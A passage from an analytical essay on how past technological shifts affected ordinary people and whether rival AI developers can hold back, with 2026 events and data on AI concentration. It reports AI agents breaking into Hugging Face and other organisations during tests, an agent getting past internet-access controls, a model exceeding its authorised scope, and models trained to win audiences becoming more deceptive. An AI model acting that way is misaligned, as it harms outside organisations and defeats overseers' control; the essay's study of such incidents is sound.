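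Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later improvement to new kinds of work and a shift in power. Railways and new industries gave people tasks that machines couldn't do, which raised demand for their labour. They say this began in the 1830s and had wide effects after about 1850. Allen puts more weight on investment. In his account, the new technology needed a lot of capital when capital was scarce, so profits grew as a share of income. Owners reinvested those profits, and the larger stock of machines and buildings eventually made labour more valuable.

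Political reform came in stages. Manchester had no members of Parliament in the industrial age until 1832. An 1833 law restricted child labour and sent inspectors into factories, and the repeal of the Corn Laws in the 1840s made food cheaper. But most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and Parliament did not fully legalise trade unions until 1871. Wages had begun to rise before these men could vote, so the vote cannot have started the improvement, though it may have helped workers keep and extend it.

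### Armies that needed everyone

Governments have sometimes needed ordinary people more urgently than employers did. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible because states could now move and supply millions of soldiers. In the later twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. If being needed gives people power, ordinary citizens should have gained most while states relied on mass armies.

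In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage tested this using the top rates of inheritance tax in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They compared countries that had at least 2% of their people in the armed forces during a war to countries that did not, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for trends that affected them all. Mass mobilisation was followed by much higher taxes on large inheritances, while extending the vote had little effect. In the United States, the top rate of income tax also rose, from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

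Scheve and Stasavage think the rich paid so much of the wartime increase in taxes because of concerns about fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while others made money from the war, many people thought it should conscript wealth as well. The expense of war explains why taxes rose in general better than it explains why so much of the increase fell on the rich. The fairness argument doesn't require soldiers to refuse to fight until the rich pay, although a government that depends on willing soldiers has more reason to care whether they think the war is fair.

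Most of the evidence comes from the two world wars, when other things were changing too. Unions and socialist parties were growing, and the Russian Revolution of 1917 frightened governments across Europe. The very high top tax rates also applied to few people, so the rich paid less than those rates suggest.

The evidence on voting is more mixed. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, and supporters of the change pointed to what both had done in the war. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without having fought a mass war. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries, which suggests that they feared unrest at home. About 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, but southern states still kept most of their Black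 citizens from voting. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain, but India remained a colony for nearly thirty years after the war. Military service seems to have done much more for people who already had some standing to make demands than for people who had none.

### Early farmers' bones

The shift to farming, the oldest large change in production, left no wage records, so researchers study skeletons to see how it affected people. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, George Armelagos and his colleagues compared people buried before and after the community came to depend on maize. The later skeletons had more tooth defects and more signs of anaemia and infection. The researchers estimated that life expectancy at birth had fallen from 26 years to 19.

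Critics say such figures can mislead, because a cemetery records deaths and not the whole living population. Suppose half of all people die at 5 and the other half at 60, so life expectancy is 32.5. In a stable population, the average age in the cemetery is also 32.5. But if births have doubled over the past 55 years, twice as many children as old people die each year, and the average falls to about 23 even though the chance of surviving childhood has not changed. Farming populations often grew, so their cemeteries could make them look less healthy than they were.

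James Wood and his colleagues raised another difficulty in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). Many diseases mark bone only after months or years, so a person who dies quickly may leave an unmarked skeleton, while a hardier person who survives for years leaves a marked one. More marks could therefore mean that people had become better at surviving illness.

Height avoids some of these problems. Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues (2022) compared the height of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were on average about 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the foragers before them. Later farmers in the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages were progressively taller. The method relies on genetic predictions developed from living people, which may work less well for ancient ones. Still, together with the older studies, the results are fairly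 strong evidence that early farming was bad for many people's health, at least in parts of Europe and North America.

### Manheim's argument about AI

David Manheim argues in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) that most people who lived through the shifts to farming and industry were worse off, and had no reason to be consoled by what their distant descendants would gain. He accepts that both shifts brought enormous benefits in the long run. He agrees with the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* between AI and earlier technological revolutions, but draws a gloomier forecast from it.

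Some of Manheim's history is shaky. He says farming worsened health for about ten thousand years, but the European height data suggest that health began to recover much sooner. He also writes that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. That cannot be true, since cotton was the leading factory industry and its mills employed only a few hundred thousand people in a country of more than 18 million.

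He looked for more cases by asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, iron and the combination of electricity with computing. When he asked what each had done in the short term, it listed benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people first affected, and it gave one. He calls this a leading question. The answers, such as the suggestion that early writing mainly helped rulers tax and control people, are useful as hypotheses but are not independent evidence.

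### Vaccines, sewers and what sets them apart

Manheim names vaccines, sanitation and infection control as clear exceptions that helped people almost immediately, and suggests refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles as others. Smallpox vaccination is the strongest example. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had eradicated it by 1980.

The size of the benefit from clean water is less certain. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water caused nearly half the fall in death rates in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect, though filtration still saved infants' lives. One commenter on Manheim's essay argued that sanitation caused poverty where it arrived before better farming, because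 the population outgrew its food supply. Even if that happened in some places, families whose children survived are unlikely to have seen clean water as a harm.

Manheim argues that "directly good things are good", while technologies that affect production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first. This fits vaccines but fits farming less well, because food is directly good, yet farming caused harm through crowding, poorer diets and rulers who could tax a stored harvest.

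When a technology changes work or war, it helps to ask whether others came to need the people it affected, and whether those people could refuse.

| People affected | Were they needed more? | Could they refuse or leave? | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people after the cotton gin | Yes | No | More forced labour, sales and broken families |
| Weavers after mechanised spinning | Yes | Yes | Good wages |
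| Weavers after the power loom | No | Yes, but with few better jobs | Real wages more than halved |
| Citizens in the age of mass armies | Yes | Mainly by acting together | Higher taxes on the rich, and votes for some |

The first two rows show that people don't always gain when their work is needed. Rising demand helped weavers, who could sell their own work, but hurt people whom others could sell. The third row shows that freedom is worth much less to people whose work has lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues are right that losing economic value is dangerous, but the power they fear people will lose also depended on rights that many people had to win separately.

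A vaccine protects a person whether or not an employer needs her, and it makes her neighbours safer too. AI could give patients better medical advice while lowering the pay of the people who used to provide it.

### How much a few cases can predict

With so few cases, the forecast can depend on which ones are counted. A simple rule for small samples adds one to the number of harmful cases and two to the total, then divides the first by the second. If farming and industry are the only cases, both harmful, the rule gives a 75% chance that the next transformation will be harmful at first. If all five of ChatGPT's transformations count as harmful, it gives 86%. Adding Manheim's six benign examples to those five lowers the chance to 46%. Bicycles were clearly a smaller change than farming, but there is no agreed threshold for how large a change must be to count.

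Manheim recognises that the sample is small. He offers 2:1 odds, about 67%, that if superintelligence exists in 2040 and the future has turned out at least moderately well, people will widely agree that AI was clearly harmful for some period. He also wonders whether the harmful period will be shorter this time, since he estimates that it lasted 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry. Two rough estimates cannot support extrapolating another hundredfold reduction, to one year, and a single year could still include a catastrophic war.

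The cases show how harm can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Recovery may also be less likely than they suggest. Anton Korinek, an economist quoted by Knowable Magazine, argues that AI able to do any cognitive task could leave few economic roles that only humans can fill. British wages eventually rose because employers needed people for work the machines could not do. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, workers may have to get their share of the gains through ownership or politics rather than wages.

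## Whether rivals who mean well can hold back

In most of the historical cases, someone wanted land, captives or revenge, so it is hard to tell what rivalry does by itself. Experiments can exclude those motives.

### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

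The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They wrote two versions of each. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. In the first training method, El and Zou taught each model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred. In the second, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then looked for falsehoods and other faults.

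The table gives the share of messages with each fault before and after training by the second method, which on average won more contests.

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
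| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures got worse. One trained model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

The headline numbers overstate the size and consistency of the effect. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, means about 49 false posts in 1,024 instead of 17. That rise was in Qwen's posts, while Llama's became more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by demographic facts such as age and income instead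 of life stories, misleading sales claims and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only read the pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

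The figures also give a rough idea of how much a company would have lost by being honest. After training by the second method, Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests against its untrained self, a gain of 5.9 points. Only 2.6% of its pitches contained a misleading claim. Even if every one of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for less than half of the gain. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, a company could have thrown out the misleading pitches and kept most of its advantage. The harm here therefore looks more like the result of carelessness than of competition that left companies no choice. This experiment is good evidence that competition can produce harm that nobody asked for, but weak evidence for premise 4, the claim that whoever declines a harmful advantage loses out to rivals.

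Some companies already take precautions. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block for sales or social media.

### Striking first out of fear

Unlike the language models, which had to compete, the human players in *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) could choose whether to compete, in a game where neither had anything to gain by attacking. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the experiment, each player got 1,500 points if neither pressed a red button. Pressing it took 100 points from the player who pressed and 1,000 from the opponent, and disabled the opponent's button.

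A player who strikes first gets 1,400 points. If *p* is the chance that the opponent will strike, a player who waits can expect 1,500 − 1,000*p* points. Striking is better when *p* is more than 10%, so a player who is 85% sure that the opponent means well and won't strike should still strike first.

Simunovic and colleagues report that a significant proportion of players struck first when their opponent could attack. (Hey Sigmund puts it at "most", which is stronger than the original abstract.) Players attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders, which suggests that hostility to outsiders wasn't the reason. A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), also found that people struck out of fear rather than spite.

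A game played for points is a poor guide to how a government would behave with its survival at stake. But the red-button game isolates a problem that is easier to solve than the one in the two-holder table. In that table, each holder gained by using the technology whatever the other did, so only a penalty or the prospect of retaliation could stop them. In the red-button game, both players do best if both wait, so convincing each player that the other will wait would be enough.

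Talking can help rivals hold back. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to the original 100 tonnes, so each could catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each took 12, the lake would hold 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, too little for everyone to catch 12 again. Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best kept it stocked for a year in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents overfished more when they couldn't talk to one another, and did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did.

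Those models are old now, and newer ones may do better. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that frontier models showed sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises, but a player can use such reasoning to make threats as well as to avoid them.

### What AI developers did, February to September 2026

AI companies say they would like to be more careful if their rivals were too. Their actions in 2026 give some idea of how careful each would be if its rivals were not.

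Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version that took effect on 24 February dropped that pledge. Under the change, which Semafor and the newsletter Transformer both covered, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivalry is the best explanation, because a model with poor safeguards is just as dangerous when a competitor is close behind. In the race model, too, the size of a leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

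In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

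Concern about safety most likely motivated the signatories, since many of them would presumably lose money if their employers grew more slowly. But they wanted someone to provide a way of restraining everybody, which is missing according to premise 5, and did not ask their own companies to stop first.

OpenAI gave more details of its pause on 18 August. It had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a post in which the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet stricter standards. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Safety and self-interest both explain these decisions, since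 a company whose models have just broken into another organisation has good reason to prevent a second break-in, whatever its rivals are doing.

Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

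1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction.

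Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a reputation for responsibility might have helped the sale. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the proposal was about safety or strategy. Both probably played a part. The step each company took alone, using evaluators, was the least demanding one. Evaluators don't slow a company down much, but they can show its rivals that it is holding back. Players in the red-button game have no way to show this.

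Later that month, OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got past controls on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to continue with both, so safety is the best explanation for its decisions. However, businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the shelved model may have been worth less than it seemed.

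On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, so the accord's main purpose was probably to let him respond to public alarm without restricting anyone.

### The autumn delay and what it cost

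Most of these pauses followed an accident or a bad test result, but Anthropic then announced one that did not. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.

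WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an argument that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though more than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

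Others kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic itself released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

A second measure better shows what the company will do alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Anthropic is therefore accepting about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it thinks everyone should accept. Part of the gap may be caution about an untested rule, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment. But the gap is also roughly what premise 4 predicts for a company that wants to be careful and fears falling behind.

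It isn't clear that Anthropic lost much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. It also questions whether outsiders can check that the delay happened, since they never saw the original schedule. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the blogger accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

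That filing listed the delay among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. But each new model costs far more than the last, and Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that investors would more easily see a route to profit if the companies spent less on racing. His view appears in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same UA.News article. If he is right, the leading companies may want a joint slowdown for their own benefit as well as everyone else's. That would make a slowdown more likely, but it would also give smaller competitors a reason to be suspicious.

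Amodei also thinks rivals can hold back because competition can produce a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that attract staff and customers without slowing a company down. It is less convincing for long delays, which are expensive to copy. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races at once, and that even the best safety practices are still nowhere near good enough to justify the race to develop AI faster.

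OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. The company says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and it wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before they pass each threshold. It suggests perplexity as a measure, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

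According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's plan doesn't identify anyone to verify compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Amodei would give verification and enforcement to public agencies or licensed inspectors, with power to block a model. His proposal is the more complete answer if companies gain by cheating. OpenAI's plan could be enough if companies only fear being the only one to hold back, but they would still need a measure they all trusted.

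Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may also be breaking the laws against cartels. These laws usually protect customers, but here they could stop companies from making an agreement that would protect bystanders. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### Two treaties

Governments don't face that obstacle, and they have sometimes persuaded rivals to give up something valuable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the refrigerator chemicals in Nielsen's example, by the end of the century, and later versions ended production almost everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of germ weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

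The two treaties began from very different incentives. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the CFC limits would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had joined, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States, the most important participant, would thus have gained by acting alone, so Premise 4 was false for it.

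Substitutes made this possible. A few chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell replacements. The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch.

Countries could cheat, but cheating was hard to hide because CFCs end up in the air, where others can measure them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China promised to crack down, and emissions soon fell again.

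Biological weapons leave no such trace. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it already had nuclear weapons to deter attack and so lost little by holding back. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but evidently still thought biological weapons worth having. Nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories. A treaty member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

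In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Fear may have been part of the Soviet motive. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Earlier inspections might have reassured people like him, but they would also have exposed the Soviet programme, so leaders who wanted the weapons had good reason to refuse.

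The table compares the treaties with the position of AI developers at the end of 2026.

| | CFCs | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others detect cheating? | Yes, by measuring the air | Rarely, without inspections | Partly, if companies admit evaluators |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, other chemicals | For deterrence, nuclear weapons | None as valuable as a better model |
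| How many must agree? | A few large producers at first | Every state with the skill | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Is there a penalty? | Loss of trade | A complaint that the accused could veto | None for breaking a voluntary promise |

The small number of developers is encouraging, but a single large cheat can defeat an agreement. The Soviet Union did this to the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the treaty's main sponsors. The lack of a substitute is probably the biggest difference between AI and CFCs. DuPont could replace CFCs with a different product, while an AI company that gives up a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on inspection and penalties than the ozone treaty did.

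### Stronger policing and who would control it

Bostrom applied this reasoning to an extreme case in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". If a future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation, punishing people afterwards would be useless. He argued that the world might then need policing that could stop any individual or small group before they acted, and global governance strong enough to stop any state.

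To show what the first might involve, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could intervene. He wasn't recommending that anyone build this now, and he warned that even preparing such a system would risk totalitarian rule, whether or not anyone planned to switch it on.

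The main objection, and a serious one, is that whoever controlled the system could find every opponent as easily as every terrorist. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 20% without an authority running such a system and 2% with one. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the authority makes things worse once the chance that someone captures it is more than about 18%. If tyranny would be half as bad, the threshold is about 36%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but loyal AI could make a captured authority much harder to overthrow than past police states, which needed many informers and guards.

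Strong policing is easier to justify when there are fewer people to police. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and a lot of electricity, both of which inspectors can find without watching anyone's home. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power and leave smaller ones alone.

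Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects even to this narrower version. He says the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The rules could hurt Le Pogam's company, but he has identified a real gap. A president allied with one AI company, as in the Forethought estimate, could use the regulator to block all the others.

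An authority is less dangerous if it can stop projects but not run them, and if its orders apply equally to every developer. Amodei would also let American states keep stricter rules than the federal government's, so that one captured agency couldn't remove every restriction. But a captured agency could still block projects unfairly, so courts would need the power to overrule it quickly.

Inspecting data centres may also work only for a while. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch far more places or miss some dangerous projects, and each expansion of their powers would bring them closer to the system Bostrom imagined.

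## Whether AI power is concentrating or spreading

The number of places inspectors would have to watch depends on how far AI spreads. People who disagree about whether it is spreading are often measuring different things. A company could let everyone use its best model and still be the only one able to build it. Another company could match that model but have to rent its computers from the same few owners as everyone else. It therefore helps to ask separately who can build the best models, who may use them, who owns the computing power, and who receives the income.

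### Who can build the best models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into an index of AI ability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between that point and June 2026, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks.

The lead changed hands less often between companies than between models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days in a row, more than half as long as it had led with GPT-4. The count also treats any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

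Epoch AI found, in data that included models from December 2025, that American developers had built every leading AI model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Open-weight models are a better guide to how far the ability spreads, because anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

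The measured lag depends on what "significantly better" means. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When they instead required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Two later estimates use other measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index of cyber ability, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

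| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, lenient test | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, strict test | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The four-month figure is probably too low. Over the same period, the best open-weight models were 8 index points behind on average. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

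The real gap may be even larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and no public index can include those.

Headlines about open models matching the frontier therefore need careful reading. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. The result is impressive for an open-weight model, but it comes from one test in one field. Raschka's figure of 93 days is stronger evidence that the gap is small. It is shorter than the smallest gap between the two countries in the earlier data, but because the methods differ, the comparison doesn't show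 that the gap has narrowed.

### Who may use them

Far more people can use a strong model than can build one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, equal to roughly a tenth of the world's adults. The number has probably grown since.

Those users don't get everything the developers have. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Companies in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix bugs before the public had access, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI divided access differently when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Paying ChatGPT users were to get the model, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would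 have its full cyber abilities.

Restricting access in this way can protect people who don't have access. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but if it found a good share, everyone who installed the fixes became safer. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months at cyber tasks, defenders have about that long to fix vulnerabilities before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

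Restricted release makes attacks less likely, but it also gives the developer power over other companies, even if the developer uses that power well. The developer decides which companies join the programme, and those left out have to wait for others to find the flaws in their software.

User counts also don't show how much AI each person uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. That was 62% more than in September. A person with a $20 monthly subscription would take ten years to spend $2,400. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, more than double the amount a month earlier. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower than these prices. Even so, a tenth of the world's adults can have access to AI while a few hundred people get far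 more help from it than the rest.

### Who owns the computing power

Ownership of the machines looks much more concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Together, those two companies now plan to spend more in 2026 than all four spent in 2025.

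Higher spending doesn't by itself mean greater concentration. Suppose the four companies' $410 billion had been 68% of a world total of $600 billion. If everyone else had also increased spending by 77%, the four companies' share would still be 68%. The totals also include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The figures do show how much a newcomer would have to spend to own computing power on the same scale.

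The owners rent much of this computing power to others, including AI developers that compete with them. A developer that can switch suppliers has some protection against any one of them, but less when computers are scarce. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated companies that supply computing power and data, which AI developers depend on heavily, as only minimally vulnerable to most AI risks. They also gave these companies comparatively little responsibility for dealing with those risks.

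Owning computing hardware matters most for developing the most advanced models. As models get cheaper to run, people with modest hardware can match the abilities of older models, but they still can't train the next leading model.

### Who receives the income

Businesses are steadily adopting AI, but the effect on profits has been slower to appear. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

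Developers of closed models may also find it harder to keep their income as open models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. A customer who can get the same work from a freely available model has less reason to pay a high price for a closed one. Some of the money that would have gone to a few developers would then stay with their business customers.

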